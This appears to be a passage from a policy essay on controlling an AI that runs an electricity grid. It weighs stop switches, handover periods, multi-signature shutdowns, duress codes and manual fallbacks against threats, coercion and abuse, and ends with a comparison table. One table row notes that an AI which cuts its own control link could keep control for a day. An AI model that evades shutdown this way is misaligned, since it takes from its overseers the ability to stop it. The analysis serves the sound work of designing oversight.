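One objection to all these changes is that a stop is useless unless people mind it, and if they do, whoever controls it has leverage. Some designers want this leverage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a mutual veto in which each group of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding licences. Its purpose would be to give countries behind in AI "leverage to negotiate" for a slowdown or a share of the technology. Good fallbacks would defeat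 that purpose, so governments would have to choose between a bargaining tool and a safety device that hurts as few people as possible.

The objection is correct for the grid, but the changes greatly reduce the leverage. In the original design, one executive could demand up to £20 million. After the changes, a refusal can last only a week, and a stop of that length costs £4.6 million on average. Even if the government thinks the controllers are 50% likely to carry out a threat, they can extract at most £2.3 million, which they have to split three ways. They also have to give a public reason and start again a week later.

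The objection also doesn't distinguish the company's losses from everyone else's. If operators can run the grid by hand, a shutdown does little harm to patients, but the company still loses its fees. A regulator can therefore pressure a careless company without endangering hospitals.

This reply fails if people cannot do the AI's job. A grid with millions of solar panels and home batteries might be too complicated to balance by hand, in which case practice would not bring the cost of a stop down to £4.6 million. The region could instead keep a second AI under different controllers, or keep enough of the grid simple for people to run. The reply is also weaker if one company balances forty regions, because all forty could lose their AI on the same day and have no neighbours with power or trained operators to spare.

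A region that could make only one of the changes should choose the tested fallback. It reduces what anyone can gain from a shutdown, including a controller, a kidnapper or a minister. Most of the other changes only make it harder for particular people to cause one.

| Design | Controller threatens a stop | Outsider coerces the controllers | Controller is too important to arrest | How someone could abuse it |
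|---|---|---|---|---|
| One executive, immediate stop | Can demand up to £20 million | One victim is enough | Yes | Threaten, kidnap or kill her |
| 24-hour handover | Up to £6 million | Police have a day to respond | Less so | An AI that cuts its own link keeps some control for a day |
| Tested fallback, second supplier | £0.5 million to £2.3 million | Much less to gain | Hardly | Hack the second system, or order stops too lightly |
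| Office with successors | Little change | Killing the holder achieves little | No | Bribe a deputy or take over the appointments |
| Three signatures out of five | Three must conspire | Three victims needed | No | Put pressure on an authority that all five obey |
| Separate restart | Cannot sell a quick restart | Forced signatures cannot restart the system | Little change | Reviewers delay until somebody pays |
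| Duress codes | No change | A captive who has to sign can raise the alarm | No change | Lock holders out, or falsely claim coercion |
| Published grounds, time limits, appeal | Must give reasons every week | Little change | Little change | Stage an incident, or tighten the rules during a dispute |
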